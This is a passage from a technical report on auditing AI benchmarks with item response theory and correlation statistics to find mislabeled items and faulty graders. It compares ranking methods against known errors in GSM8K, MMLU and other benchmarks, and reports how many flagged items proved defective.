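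Since shifting, stretching or reversing the ability scale changes no prediction, the analyst has to fix it. Land and Bikel add a penalty to the quantity that their program minimizes:

10 × [(mean of θ)² + (standard deviation of θ − 1)²].

This pulls the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. Programs that assume abilities follow a standard normal distribution fix the scale through that assumption. Neither method determines the scale's direction, so when discriminations can take either sign, the analyst should check that θ rises with the total score and reverse all the signs if it does not.

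Benchmark data are hard to fit with these programs because benchmarks have many items and few test takers. A four-parameter fit to Land and Bikel's data has about 80,000 parameters, and each item's four must be estimated from at most 114 results. Even the two-parameter fit fails in the six-model example. Every item splits the models perfectly, so a steeper curve always fits better, and the estimates of *a* diverge to plus infinity for items 1 to 4 and to minus infinity for item 5. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the same failure and add that estimates of *b* diverge similarly for items that nearly every model passes or fails.

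The usual remedy is a prior, an assumption about which parameter values are plausible, which is weighed against the data during fitting. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how much priors help. They randomly split their models into two halves, fitted each half separately and took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. Without priors, these items kept only 28% of their discrimination in the second half on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 38% on the similar HarmBench. With priors, they kept 68% on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench.

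Curves with more parameters make the problem worse. The four-parameter curve includes the three-parameter curve as a special case, so its best fit can't have a lower likelihood. On several of the eight safety benchmarks, the fitted four-parameter curve did have a lower likelihood, so the program had not found the best fit. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, instead trained neural networks to produce the four parameters, using 12 models' results on 41,871 items. The networks predicted 80% of held-out results correctly, compared with 71–72% for four conventional fitting methods. But each item still had only 12 results to determine four parameters, and predicting passes and fails well does not show that the parameters can identify broken graders.

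Abilities are much easier to estimate than item parameters, because each AI model attempts hundreds or thousands of items. In Bulut's data, the abilities from a two-parameter fit had a correlation of 0.995 with those from the Rasch model, so the choice of curve made almost no difference to the AI models' estimated relative abilities.

### Discriminations that cannot go below zero

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put a log-normal prior on discrimination, which rules out negative values. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) defines the discrimination parameter, *a*, as positive. Both choices are reasonable for shortening a benchmark, where the aim is to pick the most informative items. In an audit, they hide the negative discrimination that can indicate defective grading, because they force every item's curve to rise with ability.

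If a has to be positive, the best curve for item 5 is a flat line at 0.5, with a log-likelihood of 6 × ln 0.5 = −4.16. An item whose results are unrelated to ability also gets a flat line. The fit therefore can't distinguish a reversed key from pure noise, although results that get worse as ability rises are much stronger evidence of a specific error.

The difficulty estimate becomes misleading too. Suppose 25% of the panel passes an inverted item. A flat line at 0.25 requires a × (b − θ) to be about 1.1 for every model, so if a is 0.05, b is about 22, far beyond the usual range. The item then looks extraordinarily hard when its key is actually wrong. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that near-zero discrimination makes difficulty an unstable ratio, and that a single such item can dominate an average. A log-normal prior on a also makes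 values near zero very unlikely, so it pulls the estimate of a up and makes the item look more normal than it is.

If the fit allows only positive values of a, an analyst can sort items from the lowest a upward, but inverted items will be mixed in with noisy ones. It is better to leave the sign free and stabilize the fit with a prior that is symmetric around zero. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this in a supplementary analysis and found negative values: HarmBench had an average loading of +0.92 and OR-Bench-Hard −0.64. OR-Bench-Hard rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful, so models that refuse a lot do badly on it. The negative sign came from a real trade-off between two kinds of good behaviour rather than from broken graders.

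Some existing software allows discriminations to be negative. The nessie library for finding annotation errors includes a detector, based on the 2021 paper by Rodriguez and colleagues, that fits a two-parameter model and flags every item with a negative discrimination. *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026), which describes a system for building benchmarks for embodied agents such as robots, reports discriminations from −2.60 to 2.62 in a panel of 11 models. Its protocol combines the discrimination with the item-rest correlation and repeats the fit on resampled panels to check how stable the results are. This is a sensible precaution with so few models, because one unusual model can change the sign of an item's discrimination.

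### Estimating ability from the items that agree

Land and Bikel deal with contamination by estimating ability and item parameters in two stages. The first stage uses only items whose item-rest correlation is above 0.2. They calculate this correlation within each of 32 subsets, such as the mathematics questions of one benchmark, so an item has to correlate with others of its kind. Of the 19,164 items left after cleaning, 16,300 qualified.

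The first fit is simple because it only has to place the models on the scale. All items in a subset share one discrimination, the floor c is the chance of guessing right (one half or one quarter), and the ceiling d is 1. The second stage holds every model's θ fixed and fits all 19,164 items, including the 2,864 that had not qualified. With θ fixed, one item's parameters no longer affect another's, so the items can be fitted separately and in parallel, which avoids a search through 80,000 parameters at once.

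In the six-model example, items 1 to 4 qualify and item 5 does not. When the models are scored without item 5, M3 and M4 are no longer tied, and item 5 is then measured against a scale set without it.

The cutoff only decides which items help to set the scale. It excluded 97% of the items that later turned out to have a falling curve, but these made up only about 30% of the excluded items. Most of the others were only weakly related to ability, or too easy or too hard to show a clear relation. The filter can make mistakes because its item-rest correlations come from the contaminated test. With two copies of item 5 in the example, it would wrongly exclude item 3. An analyst can reduce this risk by repeating the filter with correlations based only on the items kept in the first round.

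To check whether the curves described the data, Land and Bikel hid a random 10% of the results, refitted all the parameters to the rest and predicted the hidden results. The average log-likelihood per hidden result was −0.271, compared with −0.339 for a prediction that used only each item's pass rate. The fit was worst on the subsets with the highest rates of detected mislabels, as one would expect if wrong answer keys produce results that a single ability scale has trouble explaining.

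### Forcing the ceiling to 1 and to 0

Land and Bikel keep a positive in the second stage as well, but they let the ceiling fall below the floor, which allows the curve to fall. They fit each item twice. With d = 1 the curve is the three-parameter one, which rises from c towards 1. With d = 0 it falls from c towards 0:

P = c(1 − σ(a(θ − b))).

The program finds the best a, b and c for each item twice, once with d = 0 and once with d = 1. The item's score, Δℓ, is the average log-likelihood per model with d = 0 minus the average with d = 1. A positive score means the falling curve (d = 0) explains the results better.

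Suppose the six models have abilities of −1.5, −0.9, −0.3, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.5. For item 5, the best-fitting rising curve is again a flat line at 0.5, with an average log-likelihood of ln 0.5, or −0.69. A falling curve with c = 1, b = 0 and a = 15 gives the bottom three models a chance of passing of about 0.99 or more and the top three about 0.01 or less, so its average log-likelihood is −0.004. The score is therefore about +0.69. Item 3 has the reverse pattern and scores −0.69.

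Real scores are lower. One item, which scored 0.158, asks which of two answers about business etiquette in Japan is better, and the keyed answer says that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. If all 114 models answered, the total difference in log-likelihood is about 18, so the results are about 66 million times as probable under the falling curve. This exaggerates the evidence, because the models are not fully independent. An organic chemistry question scored only 0.004, and its results are about 1.6 times as probable under the falling curve. Both are among the 874 items with positive scores, so an item's rank matters much more than whether its score is above zero.

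Fitting the four-parameter curve once and ranking items by their estimated ceiling is simpler but gives a worse ranking in practice, partly because many of the estimates are very close to 0 or 1. Of the 19,164 items, 12,357 had a ceiling above 0.999 and 151 had one below 0.001. A reviewer with time for 50 items would have to choose among 151 that are practically tied.

A single fit can also stop at a local optimum. One mislabeled item from RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preferred responses, got an unremarkable estimated ceiling of 0.73. When Land and Bikel started the search from a falling curve instead, it found the inverted pattern. Fitting with d forced to 1 and again with d forced to 0 ensures that the search covers both directions every time.

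The two rankings also measure different properties of an item's curve. The ceiling is the height at which the curve levels off, and the forced comparison concerns whether it rises or falls. A hard but sound mathematics item that only the best models pass may have an uncertain ceiling, but its curve rises, so its Δℓ is negative and the forced comparison does not flag it. An item whose grader rejects 70% of right answers at every level of ability also has a negative Δℓ and goes unflagged, because its pass rate rises from near 0 to 0.3, even though that ceiling is suspiciously low.

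The parameters need limits to prevent absurd solutions. Land and Bikel keep a between 1/15 and 15 and b between −2 and 2. The exact limits mattered little, except for the upper limit on b. Fixing c at the chance level harmed the ranking most, because when a wrong key contains a tempting mistake, the falling curve must be able to start well above one quarter or one half.

### Statistics that need no item response model

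Several simpler statistics use only the counts of passes and fails. For any two items there are four counts: the models that pass both (n₁₁), only the first (n₁₀), only the second (n₀₁) or neither (n₀₀). The ordinary correlation between the two columns, usually written φ, is

φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √[(n₁₁ + n₁₀)(n₀₁ + n₀₀)(n₁₁ + n₀₁)(n₁₀ + n₀₀)].

If 30 models pass both items, 10 only the first, 20 only the second and 40 neither, φ is 0.41.

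A drawback of φ is that it depends on how similar the pass rates are. In the six-model example, every model that passes item 4 also passes item 1. An easy item and a hard one can't agree better than that, but φ is only 0.32. The tetrachoric correlation is meant to solve this problem. It assumes that each item has a continuous, normally distributed score behind it and that a model passes when this score exceeds the item's threshold. The statistic is the correlation between the two hidden scores that would produce the four observed counts. A convenient approximation is

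ρ ≈ cos(π / (1 + √(n₁₁n₀₀ / n₁₀n₀₁))),

which gives 0.61 for the table of 100 models. Truong and colleagues average an item's tetrachoric correlations with all other items, and review the items with the lowest averages first.

The tetrachoric correlation becomes extreme when one of the four counts is zero, which happens often in small panels. In the six-model example, it happens for every pair of items. Item 5 has a correlation of −1 with each of the others, and items 1 to 4 all have the same average correlation of 0.5. These averages identify item 5 as the bad item but don't show any differences between the sound ones.

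Truong and colleagues also use a statistic from Mokken scaling, a method named after the political scientist Robert Mokken. For item j, in a panel of n models, it is

Zⱼ = √(n − 1) × Σₖ Cov(Xⱼ, Xₖ) / √[Σₖ Var(Xⱼ)Var(Xₖ)],

where Xⱼ is the column of results for item j and the sums run over all other items. In the example, Z is −3.27 for item 5 and 0.82 for item 3. A negative value makes an item suspicious.

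Z is closely related to the item-rest correlation. The sum of covariances in its numerator is the covariance between item j and the total score on all other items, so Z and the correlation always have the same sign. In the denominator, the correlation uses the actual spread of that total, while Z uses the spread it would have if the items were unrelated. On a long test, the ratio of these spreads hardly changes from one item to the next, so Z and the correlation should rank items almost identically, and an analyst gains little by computing both.

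Hardy and colleagues proposed the signed isotonic R². Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting curve among all those that never fall, whatever their shape. The analyst uses it to predict the results on one item, y, from the results on another, and measures the share of variance that the prediction ŷ explains:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where ȳ is the average of y. The statistic then takes the sign of the association between the two items, and an item's score is its average over all other items. Taken literally, this definition fails for an inverted pair, because the best curve that never falls is then a flat line, which explains nothing. The formal version in the paper's appendix also tries curves that never rise, and keeps whichever fits better.

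With pass/fail results, there is no curve to fit, and the statistic reduces to φ² with the sign of φ. In the example, item 5 scores −0.55 and the other four score between 0.05 and 0.16. Squaring gives strong correlations more weight, since 0.7 becomes 0.49 and 0.1 becomes 0.01. The isotonic version is more useful for items with partial credit or continuous scores, which φ and the two-parameter model don't handle. If a benchmark contains clusters of near-duplicate items, Hardy and colleagues suggest replacing the average with a median or a trimmed mean, so that a defective item doesn't score well just because it correlates with its own copies.

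All of these statistics are cheap to compute. Truong and colleagues needed about a minute for a benchmark of around 1,000 questions. Hardy and colleagues recorded the following times in seconds:

| Benchmark | Pairwise and nonparametric statistics, except tetrachoric | Tetrachoric correlations | Two-parameter fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 4.0 | 8.2 | 5.0 |
| MMLU, five subjects | 8.1 | 39.0 | 24.5 |
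| GSM8K | 22.4 | 190.5 | 15.4 |

At this size, speed is no reason to avoid an item response model. On GSM8K, the two-parameter fit was faster than the pairwise statistics. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items, from about 500,000 for 1,000 items to 220 million for Land and Bikel's 20,986. For very large benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues recommend comparing each item with a fixed number of others. At 100 comparisons per item, this would reduce the 220 million pairs to 2.1 million. A better reason to use the simple statistics is that they don't require the analyst to choose priors or limits, and most of them don't involve a search that can stop at the wrong solution.

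### Review, correction and refitting

Different statistics rank different items as most suspicious, so some analysts combine the statistics. Truong and colleagues convert an item's rank r among N items into Φ⁻¹(r/(N + 1)), the value below which a fraction r/(N + 1) of a standard normal distribution lies, and average the results over their three statistics. Among 997 items, the 10th most suspicious gets −2.33, the 100th gets −1.28 and the middle one gets 0. The difference between ranks 10 and 100 therefore affects the average much more than the difference between ranks 410 and 500, which is mostly noise.

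Reading the models' responses takes reviewers a lot of time, so Truong and colleagues first give each question to a judging model, together with the key and several responses. The judge classifies the item as valid or invalid, names the type of defect and writes a short justification, which human experts then check. Land and Bikel's judging model is given up to three justifications from high-performing models that agree with the key, and up to three from models that prefer the strongest alternative. Both sides are included because items are listed for review when strong models disagree with the key, and a reviewer who saw only those models' arguments would tend to accept them.

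Hardy and colleagues recommend that reviewers fix or remove the defective items. The analyst then scores the models again and repeats the procedure. Suppose item 5 is a yes-or-no question with a reversed key. Correcting it changes the column from 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 to 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, and M4 moves ahead of M3. The item-rest correlation of item 3, which was 0.45 with the faulty item and 0.78 without it, rises to 0.89. Such a correction may also move borderline items on or off the list.

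The response matrix is enough for this correction only because the question has two options. With four options, a 0 could stand for any of three answers, and the analyst needs the models' actual choices to grade them against the new key. For a programming task, the analyst needs the submitted code in order to run the repaired tests on it. An audit should therefore store the responses along with the scores, since regrading them takes much less compute than running the models again. When stronger models come out, the analyst can add their rows to the matrix and repeat the ranking.

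## Tests on benchmarks whose errors were already known

The easiest way to check whether these rankings find real errors is to try them on a benchmark that people have already corrected. The analyst ranks the items from the response matrix alone, then checks where the known errors fall in the ranking. This needs no new review, and the analyst can compare many statistics on the same data. The main weakness is that items with errors nobody has found yet count as sound.

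### Early trials

*β³-IRT* (2019) introduced a new item response model and tested it on classifiers that sorted artificial data points into classes. Some of the points had wrong labels. Most points with negative discrimination were mislabeled, and no point had negative discrimination when all the labels were correct. When discrimination was held fixed, the same points came out as difficult instead of easy, the distortion described in the previous section. The method works only if very few training labels are wrong, presumably because classifiers trained on many wrong labels start to reproduce them.

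In 2021, Rodriguez and colleagues applied item response theory to real questions from SQuAD. Besides difficulty and discrimination, their model estimated each question's "feasibility", which corresponds to the ceiling d. Reading the questions with the most extreme values can find errors like the one about demand for rentals, but it doesn't show how many questions with ordinary values also have errors.

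A year later, flagging by negative discrimination came last in a large comparison. *Annotation Error Detection* (Klie et al., 2022) tested 18 methods, including the negative-discrimination detector in nessie, on nine language datasets with known labeling errors. It scored the flags by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong items that are flagged). The negative-discrimination flag scored 0.02 or less on five of the nine datasets. The best method, Retag, flags an item when a model's prediction differs from the item's label. Across all nine datasets, Retag scored 0.49 and the discrimination flag 0.00. These overall scores are also harmonic means, so a zero on one dataset makes the overall score zero, but the ordinary averages are still far apart, at 0.55 for Retag and 0.17 for the discrimination flag.

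Klie and colleagues suspected that they had too few models. They used seven for classifying texts and four for labeling words and phrases, whereas Rodriguez and colleagues had 161. The flag improved only slightly when Klie and colleagues reran it on the separate predictions of a larger ensemble.

The result on ATIS, a dataset of 4,978 queries about air travel, suggests a further reason. Random wrong labels had been given to 238 of the queries. The discrimination flag missed almost all of them and scored an F1 of 0.00, when flagging every query would have scored 0.09. The errors were easy to find by other means, since Retag scored 0.81. If all seven models classify a query correctly, they all disagree with its wrong label. Retag catches such a query, but the models' scores on it are all zero, so there is no slope for the discrimination flag to detect. Adding more models would help only if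 some were weak enough to agree with the wrong label. The flag did much better on a set of currency-exchange queries with real annotation errors, where it scored 0.62 and Retag scored 0.70.

### Eighty-eight known errors in GSM8K

Truong and colleagues used a much larger panel of 90 models, taking their results on 997 GSM8K questions from HELM, a public leaderboard run at Stanford. Their list of errors came from GSM8K-Platinum, Joshua Vendrow and colleagues' revision of the benchmark, which marks 88 of the 997 questions as invalid.

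The test measured sensitivity, the share of the 88 known errors that a reviewer finds by reading the k most suspicious questions. A reviewer who reads 50 questions at random should find four or five of the errors, a sensitivity of 5%. With a perfect ranking, the 50 most suspicious questions would all contain errors, and the sensitivity would be 57%.

The three statistics tested were the average tetrachoric correlation, Mokken's Z and the correlation with the total score. The two baselines were Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among raters, and the variance of the results on each question. The variance is highest when half the panel passes, regardless of which models pass. In the six-model example of the previous section, items 3 and 5 have the same variance, although only the strong models pass item 3 and only the weak ones pass item 5.

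All three correlation statistics clearly beat both baselines. They ranked many of the known errors near the top, and a reviewer who read further down the rankings found few more. None of the three flagged every error, and each flagged a somewhat different set.

Truong and colleagues therefore tried combining the three statistics, by averaging the transformed ranks and by voting. In the votes, each statistic flagged the questions with a transformed rank below −0.5, about 307 questions or the most suspicious 31%. Requiring all three votes found errors faster at first but fewer in the end than requiring only one, and a majority vote fell in between. Voting is imprecise at this threshold, because even if one statistic's 307 questions included all 88 known errors, fewer than three in ten of the flagged questions would be errors. A vote also gives the reviewer no order in which to read them.

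The votes are also not fully independent, because Z and the item-rest correlation should rank items almost identically, for the reason given in the previous section. Hardy and colleagues later found that the two differ by no more than 0.001 in AUC on each of three AI benchmarks. Together, they nearly always determine the result of a majority vote of three. Truong and colleagues went back to a single statistic, the tetrachoric correlation, to choose questions for their expert review of nine benchmarks.

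### What an AUC means for a reviewer

Hardy and colleagues compared how well a much longer list of statistics found known errors in three sets of questions: GSM8K, MMLU's high-school mathematics, and five other MMLU subjects. They scored each statistic by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen bad question as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. The AUC is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

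| Statistic | High-school math | GSM8K | MMLU, five subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed isotonic R² | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.861 |
| Average φ | 0.889 | 0.872 | 0.865 |
| Average tetrachoric correlation | 0.765 | 0.872 | 0.866 |
| Item-rest correlation | 0.789 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
| Two-parameter discrimination | 0.711 | 0.873 | 0.837 |
| Two-parameter difficulty | 0.670 | 0.746 | 0.761 |

In a benchmark with 910 good items and 90 bad ones, a reviewer who checks items in random order will see an average of 455 good items before reaching any given bad one. Ranking the items lowers that average to 264 with an AUC of 0.71, 118 with an AUC of 0.87, and 82 with an AUC of 0.91. At 0.87, that is about three-quarters fewer than in random order.

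The AUC is less informative about the top of the list, where most reviewers stop. Suppose one ranking starts with 67 of the 90 bad items and scatters the other 23 at random. Another starts with 118 good items and puts all 90 bad ones next. Both have an AUC of 0.87, but a reviewer with time for 50 items would find 50 bad ones with the first ranking and none with the second. The steep start that Truong and colleagues saw on GSM8K is closer to the first. Klie and colleagues advise against using AUC to judge error detection because it makes a method look too good when most labels are correct. They prefer average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking.

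On GSM8K and the five MMLU subjects, it hardly matters which correlation statistic is used. With 90 bad items in 1,000, an AUC of 0.87 has a standard error of roughly 0.025, which is much larger than the differences between those statistics in the table. Two-parameter discrimination does as well as the correlation statistics on GSM8K and slightly worse on the five subjects.

High-school math is the exception, with 0.91 for the signed isotonic R² and 0.71 for two-parameter discrimination. The isotonic statistic's ability to capture nonlinear relationships, which Hardy and colleagues credit, can't explain this difference, because for pass/fail results the statistic is only a signed φ², and plain φ, a linear measure, scores 0.89. The difference may come from pass rates, which affect φ more than they affect the tetrachoric correlation or the discrimination parameter. If the bad items in a benchmark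 have unusual pass rates, φ will rank them as suspicious even when their discrimination is normal.

Chance may also have played a part, since this is the smallest of the three sets, with 271 questions. Hardy and colleagues repeated the comparison with more than 100 statistics on random subsamples of 50 models and 200 items from each benchmark. On average, the signed isotonic R² ranked first, the upper quartile of an item's tetrachoric correlations ranked second, and two-parameter discrimination ranked third.

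Infit and outfit, the usual IRT measures of misfit, ranked in the lower half. They measure how far an item's results are from its fitted curve. An item with a reversed key can follow a falling curve closely, so it may show no misfit if the fit allows negative discriminations. An analyst who relied on an IRT program's standard fit report could easily miss such an item.

Difficulty is a useful baseline for comparing the methods in the table. On GSM8K and the five MMLU subjects, it reaches an AUC of about 0.75 without using information about which models failed. A reviewer who started with the questions that most models fail would therefore do much better than chance. In the example with 910 good items, the reviewer would see about 228 of them before a typical bad one, and using the correlations would reduce that to 118.

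Hardy and colleagues also used two tests taken by people. The first had 31 items, 7,780 respondents and a single bad item, which nearly all the statistics ranked first. The second was a pilot of a high-school science test with 20 items and 106 respondents, in which some items were ambiguous or measured the wrong thing. On these tests they report an AUC of 0.98 for the signed isotonic R² and 0.92 for both φ and two-parameter discrimination. A test of 20 items has at most 100 pairs of a good and a bad item, so ranking a few pairs differently could account for that difference.

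### Where the lists came from

These scores depend on how the known errors were found. Vendrow and colleagues started from questions on which models disagreed with one another or confidently contradicted the answer key. If every model gives the same wrong answer as the key, the question stays off the list of errors and counts as sound. The correlation statistics would miss it too, since every model passes it. The list therefore leaves out some of the errors that these statistics are worst at finding, which makes their sensitivity look higher than it is.

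The comparison with the baselines is more trustworthy. Vendrow and colleagues used variance in predictions to find candidates, so a list built from those candidates should favor that baseline, but the correlation statistics still beat it.

The GSM8K list is also biased in the other direction. It covers ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys, but not the grading faults behind most of the 30 or so invalid questions among the first 100. If those 100 are typical, about 300 of the 997 questions are invalid, and the list includes only 88 of them. Truong and colleagues call the list a "biased subset", and their expert found 16 invalid questions that the earlier revision had missed.

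Missing labels can lower a statistic's AUC considerably. Suppose a statistic ranks all 300 invalid questions above all 697 sound ones, but puts the 300 in random order. A question on the list then ranks above all 697 sound questions and, on average, half of the 212 invalid ones that are not on the list. The statistic's AUC is (697 + 106)/909, or 0.88, even though it separates invalid questions from sound ones perfectly. Hardy and colleagues added the labels of Truong and colleagues to the GSM8K list, so the effect on their figures should be smaller, but an AUC of 0.87 could still understate how well the statistics find invalid questions.

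The test on the five MMLU subjects is circular. Truong and colleagues knew of no earlier systematic revision of these questions, so they took the labels from their own expert review, which covered only the 50 questions out of 565 with the lowest average tetrachoric correlation. The other 515 count as good although the experts did not review them. A statistic that resembles the tetrachoric correlation will therefore score well against these labels.

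The circularity can't be complete, though. If all the bad items were among the 50 lowest on the same ranking, at most 49 good items could rank below any bad one, so the tetrachoric correlation would have an AUC of at least 0.91. Hardy and colleagues report 0.87. Either their list included other items or they calculated the correlation differently, for instance from a different set of models. The circularity probably still favors the correlation statistics somewhat, which may be why they do slightly better than two-parameter discrimination on this set.

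The GSM8K test and the AUC comparison also use the same leaderboard and overlapping labels, and the two papers share two authors, so it makes sense to count the two results as one piece of evidence that correlation statistics find known errors.

### Starting from the flaws

One can also start with items known to be flawed and check whether their discrimination is low. *BenchMarker* has data for this from ten models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. Judging models checked each question against 19 rules for writing exam questions, searched for it online, and tested whether the options alone revealed the answer.

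| Flaw | Average discrimination with the flaw | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more writing flaws | 1.271 | 1.330 |
| Options give the answer away | 1.253 | 1.284 |
| Question appears online | 1.324 | 1.273 |

Questions with several writing flaws discriminate slightly less than the rest in ten of the 11 benchmarks that have both kinds, so the difference is probably not due to chance. The paper's text gives the opposite result, that flawed questions discriminate better. This report cited that claim earlier, but the averages don't support it. The mistake may come from a column of percentage changes. Most of the averages in the paper's difficulty results are negative, so the sign of a percentage change there means the opposite of what it means for discrimination.

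A gap of 4% or 5% is far too small to pick out individual questions. But most of the 19 rules have little to do with grading. For example, a question breaks one rule if its numerical options are out of order and another if its options include "none of the above", though the key can be correct in both cases. By this standard, 83% of the questions had at least two flaws. The rule that a question must have exactly one best answer does matter for grading, but these averages mix it with all the others. The judges also agreed only moderately with human annotators, and ten models are few for estimating a question's discrimination, so any real difference would look smaller than it is. The comparison is therefore a weak test of whether wrong keys lower discrimination.

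A study of adaptive testing gives a clearer answer. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted a two-parameter model to the results of 102 language models and used it to choose questions for new ones. After each response, their program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the remaining question with the most Fisher information, a measure of how much a result would sharpen that estimate:

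I(θ) = a²P(1 − P),

where P is the chance of passing. At θ = b, this equals a²/4. A question with a = 2 then has an information of 1, and one with a = 0.2 has 0.01. The program almost never picks questions with low discrimination, and Hofmann and colleagues found that many of these are mislabeled.

They then used labels from MMLU-Redux, a project that annotated MMLU questions for errors, to count the mislabeled questions in sessions of 100 questions each. Sessions averaged 0.75 mislabeled questions with random selection and 0.01 with adaptive selection. They covered six language models, each at between 61 and 94 points in its training. The sessions are not independent trials, because adaptive selection chooses similar questions for models of similar ability, but a 75-fold difference is hard to attribute to chance. This test also avoids the circularity of the five-subject list, because the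 labels came from a separate project.

Hofmann and colleagues allow only positive discriminations, which is enough to keep a question with a reversed key out of a session. Finding that question to repair it is harder, because adaptive selection also passes over thousands of sound questions with average discrimination. The result is good evidence that wrong keys are rare among the most discriminating questions in a multiple-choice benchmark, so a reviewer can safely leave those questions until last.

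## How often flagged items prove defective on review

An analyst can rank items by how suspicious they are and have reviewers inspect the top of the list, without relying on a list of known errors. This can uncover new defects. It also gives precision at k, the share of the k most suspicious items that prove defective, which is the most important number for planning an audit. Precision at k depends heavily on who the reviewers are and what they accept as a defect, and the two main studies of this kind differ on both.

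### Fifty questions from each of nine benchmarks

Truong and colleagues ranked the questions in nine benchmarks by their average tetrachoric correlation, and reviewers read the 50 most suspicious questions in each.

| Benchmark | Models | Questions | Share reviewed | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90 | 997 | 5% | Psychologist specializing in mathematics assessment |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 79 | 271 | 18% | The same psychologist |
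| AIR-Bench | 41 | 5,693 | 0.9% | One of the benchmark's authors |
| ThaiExam | 40 | 560 | 9% | Native speaker of Thai |
| MedQA (medical board exams) | 91 | 998 | 5% | Two licensed medical professionals |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 79 | 252 | 20% | The same two professionals |
| MMLU professional medicine | 79 | 261 | 19% | The same two professionals |
| OpenBookQA (science and common sense) | 91 | 500 | 10% | Checked against public sources such as Wikipedia |
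| MMLU, five subjects | 79 | 565 | 9% | Checked against public sources such as Wikipedia |

On the benchmark with the highest precision, 42 of the 50 flagged questions (84%) were defective. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs*, the researchers' own summary, correctly gives this figure as a maximum ("up to 84%"), but *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), gives it as the precision across all nine benchmarks.

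To judge whether a precision is high, we need to know how many defects a reviewer would find without the ranking. In GSM8K, about 30 of the first 100 questions were invalid. Fifty questions chosen at random would therefore include about 15 invalid ones, so even a precision of 84% would be less than three times as good as chance. The review has no such comparison for the other eight benchmarks. The reviewers also knew that a statistic had flagged these questions, which may have made them look harder for faults.

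Some of the defects are indisputable. An econometrics question in MMLU asks what a parsimonious model is, and the keyed answer is a model that "includes too many variables". In a chemistry question, a formula from the worked solution is listed as the first option, which moves every real answer down one place, but the key still points to the second option. Another question begins "Consider an identical situation to that of question 21", but the benchmark doesn't include question 21 with it.

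Other verdicts depend on how strict the reviewer is. One question asks for the factors of 36 − 9x², and three of its four options multiply out correctly. The keyed answer is 9(2 − x)(2 + x), the only one that is fully factored. The reviewer counted the key as incorrect because the question doesn't ask for a complete factorization, but many teachers would accept the key.

A MedQA question describes a woman with a diabetic emergency and low blood potassium, and the answer key gives potassium replacement as the next step. The reviewers classified the key as incorrect, but the fault they describe is in the question's laboratory values, which don't fit the diagnosis. The key matches standard treatment, because insulin would lower her potassium even further.

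In a ThaiExam question, a doctor is hurrying back to a badly injured patient when the national anthem starts, and people are supposed to stand at attention. The keyed answer is to keep running but take a route where nobody can see. The reviewer called the question ambiguous because running back by the quickest route is at least as defensible. But the examiners may have meant to test knowledge of Thai social norms, in which case the question works as intended. So the 84% is best read as the share of questions a careful expert would want to change, and the share with a wrong key is lower.

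The AIR-Bench review shows that the ranking can also find graders that are too lenient. One prompt asks how a family restaurant in Mumbai could start keeping its accounts digitally, and the grader passed any response that mentioned consulting a professional. The same review found the prompt about a "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", which favors models that misunderstand the question and therefore correlates negatively with the other items.

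### A judging model's first pass

Truong and colleagues also tested using OpenAI's o1 for the first review, on the first 100 GSM8K questions. The prompt told o1 to solve each problem and compare its answer with the key, then look for ambiguous wording, and finally check the grades. It also described how the grading script works, with examples of right answers the script had rejected.

Truong and colleagues report that the judge, o1, identified invalid questions with 98% precision. A single pass over these questions can't produce that figure. Only 30 of them were invalid, so precision would be 100% with no false flags and at most 30/31, or 97%, with one. The 98% may instead be accuracy, meaning that 98 of the judge's 100 verdicts agreed with the human reviewer's.

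In either case, the figure measures the judge and not the statistical ranking, because o1 read the first 100 questions in the benchmark. About 28 of the 30 invalid questions had the grading fault that the prompt described in detail. Without such a description, a judge would probably find it harder to spot an outdated medical answer key or a misread Thai numeral.

### The 874 items flagged by 114 models

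Land and Bikel's audit has a larger panel and a verdict on nearly every item, flagged or not, but most of the verdicts come from a model. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, read other models' arguments for and against each key and assigned a reference label. "Mislabel" meant the alternative answer was objectively better. "Subjective" meant both answers were acceptable and the disagreement came from different standards, such as how much detail an answer should have. The other labels were for correct keys and for cases where the judge was unsure.

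Land and Bikel then read every item with a score above 0.05 themselves, 522 in all, except those in GPQA Diamond. They assumed that all of GPQA's answer keys were correct because checking them takes expert knowledge, so the six flagged GPQA items count as false alarms. GPT-5.4 alone judged about 350 flagged items with lower scores.

The method flagged the 874 items with positive scores, out of 19,164 in the fit. According to the reference labels, 81% of the flagged items were mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. That is about 708 defective items among the flagged and roughly 550 among the rest. A reviewer picking from all the items at random would find a defect about 6.6% of the time, so reviewing flagged items finds defects 12 times as often.

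Precision falls further down the list. In the top half (437 items), 92.7% were mislabeled or subjective, which implies about 69% in the bottom half. The often-quoted figure of 95% in the top 200 is stricter in that it counts only wrong labels as successes, but it also excludes subjective items from the list, so they don't count as failures. A reviewer would have to read some of those subjective items to reach the 200th item on the shortened list.

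### Comparison with simpler rankings

Land and Bikel tried several other ways of ranking the same items. The table shows the percentage of listed items that were defective. The two columns for wrong labels leave out subjective items, and the other two count them as defects.

| Ranking | Wrong labels, top 100 | Wrong labels, top 200 | Wrong or subjective, top 437 | Wrong or subjective, top 874 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
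| Falling against rising curve | 98.0 | 95.0 | 92.7 | 81.0 |
| Failures among the ten ablest models | 89.0 | 91.5 | 90.8 | 78.6 |
| Classifier trained on a, b, c and d | 93.0 | 90.0 | 88.6 | 74.0 |
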